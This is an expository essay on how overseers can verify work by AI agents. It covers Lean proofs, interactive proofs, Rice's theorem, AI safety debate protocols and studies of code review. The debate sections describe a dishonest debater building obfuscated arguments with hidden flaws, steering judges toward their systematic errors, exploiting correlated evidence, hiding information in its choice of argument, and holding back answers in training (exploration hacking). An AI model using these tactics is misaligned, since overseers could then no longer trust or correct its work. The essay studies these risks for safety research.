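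The check covers the theorem but not the 166-page paper that OpenAI published alongside the Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how a Lean proof can differ from the written one. They gave Astra a faulty proof that x<sup>3</sup> − x<sup>2</sup> − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)<sup>2</sup>, which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. Astra used the correct factors, (x − 1)<sup>2</sup>(x + 1), in its Lean proof, and Lean accepted it. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

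Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between the Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean version. In one lemma, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of a function to control m derivatives of another, while the closest Lean result uses m + 5. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, but they argue that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem.

Readers can also learn nothing from a correct proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, said that "the paper is not written for humans", according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). He thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. Sunehag suggests testing whether a proof gives readers methods that reduce their work on related problems. There was some early progress by that test. One paper, posted a day after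 the release, used a language model to inspect the Lean code and prove a further result, and another explained part of the construction more accessibly.

The distinction matters most to an overseer after the first approval. Suppose an agent submits the 200 interacting functions that control access to records, along with a Lean proof that they follow the access policy and a ten-page explanation of why they do. The proof can justify approving the code even if the explanation is wrong. But a reviewer who then uses the explanation to judge next month's changes may be relying on an argument that nobody has checked.

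### Checking a computation without repeating it

An overseer may also want to confirm that a long computation gave the output an agent reports. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover convinces a weaker verifier by answering random questions. In 2008, Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum published an especially efficient interactive proof for computations laid out as layered circuits.

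The prover begins by stating the output. The verifier's questions turn that claim into a claim about the layer below, then the next layer down, and so on to the input, which the verifier can check alone. The protocol represents the values in each layer as a polynomial. In each round, the prover sends a polynomial, usually of degree two, and the verifier tests it at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree two agree at no more than two points. The verifier chooses from about 2<sup>61</sup> points, so a false polynomial almost never matches the true one at the chosen point. A false output therefore leads to a false claim about each layer in turn, until the verifier finds the error at the input.

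For an input of n bits and a circuit with S gates and depth d, the verifier's work is roughly

$$(n + d) \times \text{a fixed power of } \log S.$$

The table applies this to a common version of the protocol, where the number of rounds per layer is twice the base-2 logarithm of the layer's width.

| Circuit | Total gates | Rounds of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 layers of 2<sup>20</sup> gates | 105 million | 4,000 |
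| Twice as wide | 210 million | 4,200 |
| Twice as deep | 210 million | 8,000 |

In the first row, the chance that a false output survives is less than one in 100 trillion.

A theorem links circuit depth, the quantity behind opaque serial depth, to the amount of computation needed for checking. It gives an upper limit on that computation, which is low for shallow circuits. It doesn't settle whether a particular deep circuit could be checked with less computation in another way. A known limit in the other direction concerns memory. If an interactive proof works against every possible prover and its verifier takes V steps, a computer could settle the same claim alone using memory polynomial in V, though it might take far longer.

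The 2008 protocol works however much computing power the prover has, but it assumes that the prover can't predict the verifier's random choices and that the circuit is regular enough for the verifier to work out its wiring quickly. If the circuit is irregular, the verifier or someone it trusts has to process the whole wiring diagram beforehand.

Succinct arguments use cryptography to remove most of the dependence on depth. In Joe Kilian's 1992 version, the prover writes the computation in a redundant form, so that any error affects a large share of the text. It then sends a hash, a short fingerprint that commits it to the whole text, and the verifier asks to see a few random places. Apart from reading the input, the verifier's work grows only with a power of the logarithm of the running time. Going from a million steps to a trillion doubles that logarithm, from about 20 to about 40. Silvio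 Micali later removed the exchange of questions by using the hash to choose which places to reveal.

Kilian's argument is secure only if the prover can't find two texts with the same fingerprint. Otherwise it could commit to one and reveal the other. Micali's version also relies on treating the hash as a random function, and some later designs need a trusted party to set them up. The assumption that the prover can't break the cryptography is riskiest when the prover is an AI system more capable than its overseer. For example, some succinct arguments rely on lattice problems being hard, and by December 2026 *Is RSA broken?* linked to an initial assessment by a panel of cryptographers of Anthropic's findings on lattice cryptography.

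These methods could help with the coupled logic. Suppose a reviewer had a test for whether three functions can jointly expose a record. An agent could run it on all 1,313,400 sets of three and prove that every set passed. The tests can run in parallel, so they add little depth to the circuit, which suits the interactive proof. The reviewer would still have to supply the test, and if it missed some ways of exposing a record, the proof would not rule them out.

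### Ten lines that take centuries to judge

Consider a ten-line program that searches for positive whole numbers a, b and c and an exponent n greater than 2 for which

$$a^n + b^n = c^n,$$

and publishes every user's records if it finds any. The program is safe, because no such numbers exist. Establishing that took more than 350 years, from Pierre de Fermat's claim in about 1637 to Andrew Wiles's proof in 1995. The code is short and contains no trace of a long computation, so its logical depth is negligible.

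Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

No checker can always tell whether a program will ever publish the records. Suppose one could. To find out whether some harmless program P halts, we could write a new program that runs P and then publishes the records, and run the checker on it. The new program publishes the records exactly when P halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

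The theorem assumes unlimited memory, and without it the program may be unsafe. In many programming languages, a whole number that needs more than 64 bits wraps around. If the ten-line program tries a = b = c = 2 and n = 64, each power is 2<sup>64</sup>, which the computer stores as 0. The program then computes 0 + 0 = 0 and publishes the records. A reviewer who knew Wiles's theorem but forgot this limit would have approved an unsafe program.

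When a program's memory is limited, a checker can in principle always reach an answer, because a program that returns to an earlier state with no new input will loop forever. But a program with one kilobyte of memory has about 10<sup>2466</sup> possible states. A limit on running time helps more, because the checker can then run the program on every possible request, but there are about 10<sup>154</sup> possible 64-byte requests.

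Deciding whether a dangerous request is among them is, in general, as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. P versus NP is the question of whether all such problems are also quick to solve. Most researchers expect they are not, but Eisele notes that the question was still open in December 2026. A month earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for arithmetic on polynomials. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks P versus NP itself will need new mathematics.

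Even for a single request, no general method can predict the outcome much faster than running the program. Interactive proofs and succinct arguments let a verifier check the outcome without rerunning the program, because the prover runs it and supplies evidence that an overseer with only the code doesn't have.

These results concern methods that must judge every program correctly. Overseers can avoid much of the difficulty by rejecting whatever they can't verify. A reviewer who knows no number theory can still reject the ten-line program, because ordinary software has no reason to contain it. Automated checkers often work the same way, approving only programs that follow rules strict enough to guarantee a property, so they reject some safe programs. Those rejections still count towards the error rate in the assessment cost, but they may be acceptable when the agent can rewrite its code in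 a form the checker approves.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some hidden flaws are beyond the reach of any efficient test.

### The missing specification

A number's factors are easy to check partly because everyone agrees on what counts as a correct answer. The Navier–Stokes problem also had an official statement, which Charles Fefferman wrote for the Clay Mathematics Institute, but it came in four versions. OpenAI's agents settled the two that allow an outside force. The proof doesn't show whether a fluid can break down with no outside force.

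Safety requirements can rarely be stated completely. For example, a policy for the coupled logic might be that only a patient's own doctors may open the patient's records. The code could satisfy this policy and still answer a stranger's request with "You do not have permission to view Jane Smith's HIV test", which reveals that the test exists without opening any record. A Lean proof that the code follows the policy would be valid, but the code would still be unsafe. The line that prints the message is computationally trivial, but a reviewer has to know something about patients and privacy to object to it.

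As proofs get easier to produce, more of the difficulty shifts to writing the right statement to prove. A reader commenting on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* says that, for uses such as security policies, writing the statement is now the demanding human work. The reader adds that easier proofs reduce the problem somewhat, because people can revise the statement and try again. In the medical example, though, revising the policy would help only after someone had noticed what it left out.

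Safety also depends on how an agent got its result. If an agent broke into other people's computers to factor RSA-896, multiplying the factors would confirm that they were correct but wouldn't reveal the break-ins.

The Navier–Stokes proof has already caused a dispute about where its ideas came from. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related problems, partly with OpenAI's tools. Buckmaster told NPR that he believes OpenAI, or possibly its agents, knew more about the pair's approach than the company admitted. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release. It says de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it cannot rule this out. Lean can't settle the dispute because it checks the theorem, not the origin of the ideas. Any evidence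 would be in the training data, the prompts and the agents' 2.7 million messages, which take far more work to examine than the proof.

### Depth as a goal

*Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence*, a proposal on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, would have used depth in place of a specification of human values. Its aim was to favor futures that continue what humanity has worked out so far. One version of the objective was

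$$f(u) = \frac{\mathrm{depth}(u \mid h)}{\mathrm{depth}(u)},$$

where u describes the universe at some future time, h describes human history, and depth(u | h) is the depth of u for someone who already has h.

This formula rewards nearly the opposite of what the proposal intended. If an AI system wiped out humanity and filled the universe with an unrelated computation, knowing human history would save almost no work, so the two depths would be about equal and f would be close to its maximum of 1. In the discussion that followed, the proposer acknowledged that the formulas were wrong and tried others, including depth(u) − depth(u | h), the work saved by knowing human history.

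A commenter objected that an AI system could enslave everyone as parts of a giant computer, and that the result might be very deep relative to humanity. Changing the formula would not obviously fix this problem. The proposer replied that a world of people making art about the human condition would score higher, because the art would draw on human life in a way that the computer's results would not. The commenter saw no reason why the two worlds would differ predictably in depth. The proposer never proved that they would, and conceded that the idea needed a worked-out toy model.

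Bennett's slow growth law makes the objection precise for code. A safe version of the coupled logic and a version that exposes every record may differ by only one reversed comparison. A short, fast program can turn either version into the other, since it needs only the position of the comparison, about 20 bits, and an instruction to reverse it. Neither version can therefore be much deeper than the other, apart from a small shift in the significance level. This is reasonable for a measure of difficulty, because a reviewer who doesn't know which version is which faces the same job with both. But the reviewer can use a depth score at most to decide how carefully to look, not which version to approve.

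## Do oversight methods break down as arguments get deeper?

An overseer who can't judge a piece of work alone can ask a second AI system to criticize it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems this way. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. A system earns its reward only by winning. The proposal depends on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

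### One path through a million claims

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate about a code change. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The proposer traces the function on that input and defends the result. The critic then disputes a single library call, the proposer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that it doesn't match the version in use. The judge only has to look up which version is in use.

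Suppose a claim rests on ten subclaims, all of which must be true, and each of those rests on ten more, down through six levels, so that the bottom level has a million claims. If the top claim is false, at least one of its ten subclaims must be false. The critic picks that one, then a false subclaim beneath it, and reaches a false claim at the bottom after six choices. If the argument is sound, every claim at the bottom is true and the critic has no false claim to find. The judge has to check one claim at the bottom and, at each of the six steps, whether the ten subclaims support the claim above them.

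A long calculation fits the same scheme. The proposer states the result at the halfway point, the critic says which half contains the error, and 20 such halvings reduce a million steps to one. Irving and colleagues use halving to count the primes in an enormous range. The debaters narrow their disagreement to a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. In general, debate lets a judge limited to polynomial time settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if doing so takes exponential time.

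Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of a debate the judge must read. The proposer writes down the output of every gate in a circuit, and the critic gives the address of one wrong gate. The judge reads the address, the gate's output and its two inputs, which takes about

$$\log_2(\text{number of gates}) + 3$$

bits. For a circuit of 100 layers with 2<sup>20</sup> gates each, that is 30 bits. Doubling the number of layers adds one bit, whereas it doubles the rounds of questions in the 2008 interactive proof.

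Depth therefore hardly matters in the ideal model. But the model assumes that the judge never gets the last small question wrong and that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the critic always knows which subclaim is false.

### When the judge is right 99% of the time

Suppose a judge without a debate must check a chain of d steps, all of which must hold, and judges each one correctly 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of judging every step correctly is 0.99<sup>d</sup>. The table compares this with the two extremes.

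| Steps | Independent errors | Errors that always occur together | Errors spread as widely as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 90% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% | 0% |

Errors occur together when they have a common cause. A reviewer who occasionally misreads the access policy may get every step wrong on those days and every step right on the others. If a reviewer's attention instead lapses once in every hundred steps, the errors are spread out. When errors are independent, a judge would need to be about 99.9% accurate on each step to have a 90% chance of getting all 100 steps right.

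In a debate the judge decides only one claim at the bottom of the argument, so errors don't accumulate in the same way. But a debater helps choose that claim, so independence is a poor assumption. Suppose a sound argument has a million bottom claims and the judge would wrongly reject 1% of them. A dishonest critic could win on any of those 10,000 claims, and will steer the debate towards one of them.

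### A flaw that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates between people, with human judges, about physics problems. The debates ran into the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater could often construct an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither could find the error.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, the 617-digit number from the previous section. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, so both debaters know it has prime factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has none and offers two subclaims, that no factor is below some number X and that none is above it. At least one of these is false, but a critic who could reliably tell which one is false could factor RSA-2048. Dividing the ranges further leaves the critic with the same problem at every level.

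Barnes and Christiano doubt that this argument would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain why factoring is hard. The physics arguments were less conspicuous. There is also a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater takes a statement B that has an even chance of being true and asserts both "B implies F" and "if B implies F, then F". Exactly one of these is false, and which one depends on B. Applying the recipe to every new statement for 20 rounds produces about a million statements. Exactly one of them is false, and each is equally likely to be that one.

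A judge who samples steps from an argument will always find them correct if the argument is honest, and almost always if it is obfuscated. In both cases, one debater insists the argument has a flaw but admits not knowing where it is.

Whether oversight breaks down depends on how the flaws are spread through an argument and whether anyone can find them. The arguments below each have six levels, with a million claims at the bottom.

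| False claims at the bottom | Can the critic locate one? | Claims to check for a 99% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 |
| 1 | No | 990,000 |
| 10,000 | No | About 460 |
| 250,000 | No | 17 |

Barnes and Christiano conclude that overseers can trust a large argument only if random checks would expose a flaw. The argument must be small enough to search, or robust enough that its conclusion can be wrong only if many of its steps are wrong. For debaters limited to polynomial time, this restriction reduces the questions debate can settle from PSPACE to MA, the class of questions whose answers have short proofs that a randomized checker can verify quickly.

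The coupled logic, with its 200 interacting functions, could produce such an argument. An agent might claim that no three functions jointly expose a record, and support this with one subclaim for each of the 1,313,400 sets of three. If a record has already leaked through some set of three, everyone knows that at least one subclaim is false. A critic with no method for finding a faulty set can do no better than test sets at random.

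### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, require that the honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, however much computing power its opponent has. Their simplest protocol has three steps:

1. The proposer writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could check.
2. The critic names one step that it says is wrong.
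3. The judge checks that step.

The number of human judgments stays constant as the argument gets longer. The critic can find any flaw by going through the steps one at a time, so obfuscation no longer works. A dishonest debater who denied that RSA-2048 has factors would have to rule out more than 10<sup>300</sup> candidates in writing. But honest debaters have to write everything out too. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this can be impossible because a computation may be short in a form that an AI system can judge but infeasibly long in a form that a person can judge.

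Human judgments also vary from person to person. In a second protocol, the proposer states at each step how likely people are to answer yes. The two debaters jointly draw a random number, which neither can control, to determine which answer the argument uses. If the critic disputes a probability, the judge puts that question to many people and compares their answers with the stated probability.

Small errors can accumulate, so the final answer can change completely if each of T probabilities is off by about 1/T. The theorem therefore limits how sensitive the computation may be. A computation is K-Lipschitz if shifting every human probability by at most δ shifts the probability of the final answer by less than Kδ. A chain of 100 steps that must all hold has a K of about 100. A majority vote among 101 independent reviewers has a K of about 8, since mistakes tend to cancel out.

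The number of human judgments grows with K<sup>2</sup>, so the chain needs roughly 150 times as many as the vote. The published constants are also so large that even K = 1 requires about 20 million judgments of the disputed question. The theorem is therefore useful for showing how the number of judgments grows rather than for planning a review.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

The 2025 paper's prover-estimator debate is meant to avoid writing out the whole argument. A prover defends an answer, and an estimator assigns probabilities without having to find a flaw.

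1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the question into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol compares what these probabilities imply for the question with the estimator's earlier figure. The prover gains if the difference is in the direction it predicted, and loses if it is in the other direction.
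5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim.
6. At the bottom, a human judgment takes the place of the implied probability.

Suppose a dishonest prover presents the tree of a million claims with one false claim that nobody can find. The estimator gives each of the ten subclaims a 10% chance of being false. The prover doesn't know which subclaim is false either, so it will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. One level down, the error is about one percentage point, and after six levels it is one in a million, so the prover gains almost nothing.

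A dishonest estimator can do the same to a sound argument by claiming that one of its ten true subclaims is false without saying which. The protocol can't distinguish the two situations, so it rejects both arguments to be safe. An honest prover therefore has to find an argument that doesn't depend so delicately on every subclaim.

Formally, a step in an argument meets the stability condition, or is ρ-stable, if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. This must hold however the errors are related.

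| Rule for reaching the conclusion | Subclaims that are true | Errors that overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must hold | 10 of 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Majority | 66 of 99 | 17 | 3.9 |
| Majority | 50 of 99 | 1 | 50 |

In the first row, if a different subclaim is wrong each time, the conclusion fails every time even though each subclaim is wrong only 10% of the time. In the second row, 17 of the 66 true subclaims have to be wrong at once, so each must be wrong about 26% of the time for the conclusion to fail every time.

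An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem. The version of July 2026 uses each subclaim's overall probability of being wrong, as above. It proves that an honest prover with a stable argument earns an expected reward of at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>, where d is the number of levels. It must also be able to answer every subclaim it uses. Against a dishonest prover, some estimator of size

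$$O\left(\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}\right)$$

can limit the reward from wrong answers to η. Here n is the length of the question, and each operation may consult the prover's own model.

For honesty to be worthwhile, η must be smaller than the honest reward, so it must shrink in proportion to 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>. The estimator's size then grows with ρ<sup>2(d+1)</sup>. With ρ = 4, going from six levels to twelve multiplies the bound by about 67 million. Adding one subclaim at every level multiplies the bound by roughly eight. For a fixed q, the bound grows more slowly than the number of claims at the bottom only if ρ is less than the square root of q. With ten subclaims per level, ρ must be below about 3.2.

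These figures are upper limits, and a better proof might reduce them. A more basic difficulty is that the proof builds the estimator with a procedure that needs the true answers, so it shows that a good estimator exists but doesn't give a practical way to train one. When Guan and Hou (2026) trained the protocol on a small language model in *When Debate Fails*, the agents settled into degenerate strategies.

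### Two rules for the same tree

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, replace the estimator with a critic that has two options. It can show that a step in the argument is more sensitive than the agreed ρ, in which case the proposer loses, or it can pick a subclaim at random and continue the debate from there. A linear program sets the probabilities for this random choice. If a claim is false, the critic picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ, so a single debate over d levels exposes a false conclusion with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>.

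The effect is clearest in the tree with six levels and ten subclaims per claim. Suppose the proposer asserts that every subclaim is true.

| Rule for each claim | ρ | Fewest false claims at the bottom if the conclusion is false | Chance that one debate reaches a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten subclaims must hold | 10 | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| At least six of the ten must hold | 2 | 15,625 | 1 in 64 |

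A 99% chance of exposing a false conclusion takes about 290 debates under the second rule and about 4.6 million under the first. Each further level of depth still halves the chance that a single debate exposes the false conclusion under the second rule, but that is a much smaller drop than under the first.

The new protocol also gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. Its guarantees hold for each question instead of on average, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does.

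Li and colleagues also prove that if the best way of breaking down a claim has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, any protocol that treats human judgment as a black box needs at least on the order of ρ<sup>d</sup> queries to find a false subclaim. This limit counts queries that the debaters answer by predicting what a person would say, so it doesn't mean that people must answer them all. A debater can't avoid the limit by rearranging an argument in which every subclaim must hold, because ρ<sup>d</sup> is then the number of claims at the bottom level. That number is about a million whether each claim splits into ten subclaims over six levels or two subclaims over twenty.

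Protocols without a second debater have a similar requirement. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives single-prover protocols for computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. It also cites a proof that no efficient protocol of this kind works for all computations.

### Where the theorems don't reach

UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, includes the question of whether the factors for depth, branching and stability in the amount of computation the estimator needs are necessary. The list predates the corrected definition of stability, but most of its concerns still apply.

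One problem is that most real computations have at least one unstable point. For instance, an agent may begin by interpreting a vague request, and if it misinterprets it, later evidence won't help. The analysis of prover-estimator debate assumes that everyone knows which points are unstable, which UK AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

Pieces of evidence may also not be independent. Ten test reports look like a robust argument under the six-of-ten rule, but if all ten come from the same faulty simulator, one mistake can overturn the conclusion. An AI system that supplies its own evidence could exploit this.

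People also make systematic errors, and a debater could steer the debate towards questions where they do. The theorems don't rule this out because they treat human judgment as the standard of correctness. Prover-estimator debate also drops the exchange of counterarguments, which might have exposed such errors. A debater may also hold back its best answers during training so that training never reinforces them, a tactic known as exploration hacking.

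*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* likewise lists things that debate still needs: a solution to obfuscated arguments, guarantees about exploration, and good human input. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* shows that even when the verdict is correct, a debater can choose among winning arguments to convey information unrelated to the question. Experiments have not settled how often obfuscation occurs in practice, and Geoffrey Irving considers the follow-up studies too underpowered to detect it.

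### Sensitivity instead of logical depth

These theorems express the resources debate requires in terms of circuit size, the number of levels in an argument, the number of subclaims at each level, and how sensitive each conclusion is to errors beneath it. None of them uses logical depth or sophistication. Circuit depth, on which opaque serial depth is based, does give an upper limit on how much the judge must read, but for deep circuits the limit based on size is usually much lower.

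The two rules for the same tree show why logical depth can't substitute for sensitivity. Changing the rule in a written argument from "all ten" to "at least six", or back, is a quick edit, like reversing one comparison in the coupled logic, so both versions have about the same logical depth, up to a small shift in the significance level. Their sophistication curves are also nearly the same, but the guaranteed chance that one debate exposes a false conclusion differs by a factor of more than 15,000.

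Sensitivity is also easier to calculate. If an argument states how each conclusion follows from ten subclaims, the linear program includes at most 1,023 combinations of errors. Arguments in prose seldom state their rules that exactly, so someone would have to decide how much each piece of evidence counts.

But sensitivity is a property of an argument, and there can be many arguments that the same behavior is safe. An agent could defend the coupled logic with 1,313,400 subclaims about sets of three functions. For the same code, it could also find one property that rules out unauthorized access and show that each function preserves it, which takes 201 subclaims. Both arguments need all of their subclaims to hold, so the ρ of each equals its number of subclaims. A high score for the agent's own argument therefore means that this argument would be hard to check, but a much easier one may exist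 that nobody has found.

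## What predicts where reviewers actually fail?

Debate theory takes a judge's error rate as given, so it can't predict which pieces of work a judge will get wrong. Finding that out takes experiments, which software researchers have run for decades in search of a metric that predicts which code programmers will misread.

### 121 metrics and 50 Java methods

*Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) tested 121 metrics against how well people understood code. Of these, 105 described the code itself, such as its length, nesting and number of branches, 11 described its documentation, and five described the reader's experience. The 63 participants included 38 bachelor's students and 13 professional developers. Each tried to understand up to eight Java methods (named blocks of code) from a set of 50 taken from ten real systems. They could look anything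 up and had no time limit. After each method, they reported whether they had understood it. If they said yes, the code disappeared and they answered three questions about it.

This design captures false confidence, a failure that matters a great deal to an overseer. Participants claimed to understand the method in about 69% of the 444 evaluations. In nearly three in ten of those cases, or about 20% of all evaluations, they then got at least two of the three questions wrong. The questions were modest, such as what an abbreviation meant or what a call to another method did, so a wrong answer is not the same as a missed security fault. But a reviewer who can't answer them is poorly placed to find one.

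The metrics hardly predicted any of this. The team used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put items in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Of the 73 metrics left after the team removed near-duplicates, 51 had no correlation as large as 0.1 with any measure of understanding. The largest correlation for any metric was about 0.16, and the largest with false confidence was 0.11.

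Combining the metrics in machine learning models helped somewhat. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.37 with the share of questions people answered correctly, but they were typically off by about one question in three. Models for predicting false confidence identified about half the cases. On average, only 31% of the evaluations they flagged showed false confidence, compared with 20% of evaluations picked at random.

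Failures are hard to predict partly because readers differ. Scores varied slightly more between people reading the same method than between methods read by the same person. For example, four short lines of code with clear names might fetch a web cookie and attach it to a request, but a reader who doesn't know the library can't tell whether the fetch might return nothing. A metric computed from the code alone gives those lines the same value for every reader.

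Scalabrino and colleagues also interviewed five experienced developers about four of the methods. Four developers failed to understand the hardest method, yet two of the five called it understandable, including one who hadn't fully understood it. Another method seemed clear to one developer until the interviewer asked him to describe it precisely, and he noticed that he didn't know why it contained a loop.

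### Cognitive complexity and reading time

Cognitive complexity, a metric designed for understandability, does better, at least for predicting how long people take. SonarSource, which makes code-checking tools, introduced it in 2017. The metric adds a point for each break in a program's straight-line flow, such as a loop or a condition, and further points for nesting. Three conditions in a row score 3, while three nested conditions score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, so two pieces of code of the same length can have different scores.

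Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020), in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*, pooled data from ten experiments, with about 24,000 evaluations of 427 pieces of code.

| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average correlation with cognitive complexity | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correct answers | 6 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Readers' ratings of how clear the code was | 4 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
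| Time and errors combined | 6 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, which is about 29% for time and less than 2% for correct answers. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that readers made up for difficult code by spending longer on it.

This fits the idea of assessment cost, the work needed at a fixed error rate. If people can take as long as they need, harder code mainly slows them down. A reviewer with forty changes to clear before the end of the day can't slow down, so the same difficulty may lead to errors instead. An experiment that records only accuracy or only time could therefore miss a real difference in difficulty.

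These data can't locate a breakdown point, because almost all the code was simple. Only two of the ten experiments included anything that scored above 15, the default threshold for "too complex" in SonarSource's tool. The analysis also didn't control for code length, so some of the correlation with time may reflect longer code.

### How size distorts the results

Longer code tends to have more branches, more connections and more faults. A count of branches can therefore predict faults even if branches do no harm, just because the count rises with length. Partial correlation removes this effect. If m is a metric, f the number of faults and s the size of the code, then

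$$r_{mf\cdot s} = \frac{r_{mf} - r_{ms}\,r_{fs}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ms}^2)(1-r_{fs}^2)}},$$

where each r on the right is an ordinary correlation between two of the three. Suppose size has a correlation of 0.5 with faults, and two metrics each have a correlation of 0.4 with faults. A metric whose correlation with size is 0.8 has a partial correlation of zero, so it adds nothing to a line count. A metric whose correlation with size is only 0.3 keeps a partial correlation of about 0.30.

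El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999), in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics*, tested whether popular metrics of features such as coupling and inheritance predicted faults in a large telecommunications program written in C++. They counted faults that had caused failures in use. The metrics predicted these faults, as in earlier studies, but none did once the researchers controlled for class size. They concluded that many earlier studies might have shown only that bigger pieces of code have more faults.

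Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, objected that a confounder must come causally before what it confounds, and that size doesn't come before many of these metrics. The objection has some merit. If connecting two functions requires extra lines of checks, coupling makes code longer, so controlling for size also removes part of coupling's effect. But an overseer who already has a line count mainly wants to know whether a metric adds anything to it, and controlling for size shows this whichever way the causation runs.

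The answer may depend on how much code each score covers. *An Empirical Study on Maintainable Method Size in Java* (2022) describes a long dispute in which some researchers hold that size is the only metric useful for estimating maintenance. *Evidence is All We Need* (2024) points to evidence that metrics lose their usefulness mainly when applied to whole files or classes. Cyclomatic complexity, Thomas McCabe's count of independent paths through the code, can still predict maintenance problems in single methods.

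In *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 52 metrics on 118 components of software built around language models. For each component, they measured how many elements had needed repeated bug fixes, how many months it had been under active change, and how many people had worked on it. Only ten metrics remained significant for all three outcomes after the team controlled for size. The table gives average correlations for five of the metrics.

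| What the metric counts | Before controlling for size | After |
|---|---|---|
| Branches in the code (McCabe) | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Methods a component contains or calls | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Share of prompt instructions with a condition | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Distinct stores of memory or state | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Places where the code calls a language model | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Most of the surviving metrics count distinct elements that a programmer has to keep consistent. Such counts are closer to the coupled logic's 200 interacting functions than counts of lines or branches are. The two strongest metrics also held up on 20 components from six other projects. However, not every plausible measure of structure works. The number of other classes a component depends on, a standard measure of coupling, had a correlation of only 0.03 after the adjustment.

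A component's history is also an imperfect proxy for reviewers' errors. A popular component attracts more contributors and changes, even if it is easy to review. Repeated bug fixes are a better proxy, but they may occur because the code was hard to write correctly, because many people used it and reported bugs, or because reviewers missed the faults.

### Code that AI systems wrote

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Given the results on false confidence in Java, the share who actually understand AI-written changes that well may be even lower.

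The reviewer is often another AI system. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared agent-written and human-written changes in the same projects. AI alone reviewed 58% of the agent-written changes that had a recorded review, and people alone reviewed 8%. For human-written changes, people alone did 25% of the reviews. People may also have looked at changes without leaving a comment.

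Records of review activity can't show why a change was hard to judge. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could have been caused by code that was longer, harder to follow or worse.

Some researchers account for size. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that project maintainers accepted agents' security changes less often than agents' other changes, largely because the security changes were bigger. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers were less likely to accept a change, and slower to merge it, when the agent's description didn't match its code. This held even after the analysis accounted for the number of lines and files, the type of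 task and the agent. However, both studies record what reviewers decided without measuring whether they were right, and rejecting a change with a misleading description may be good judgment.

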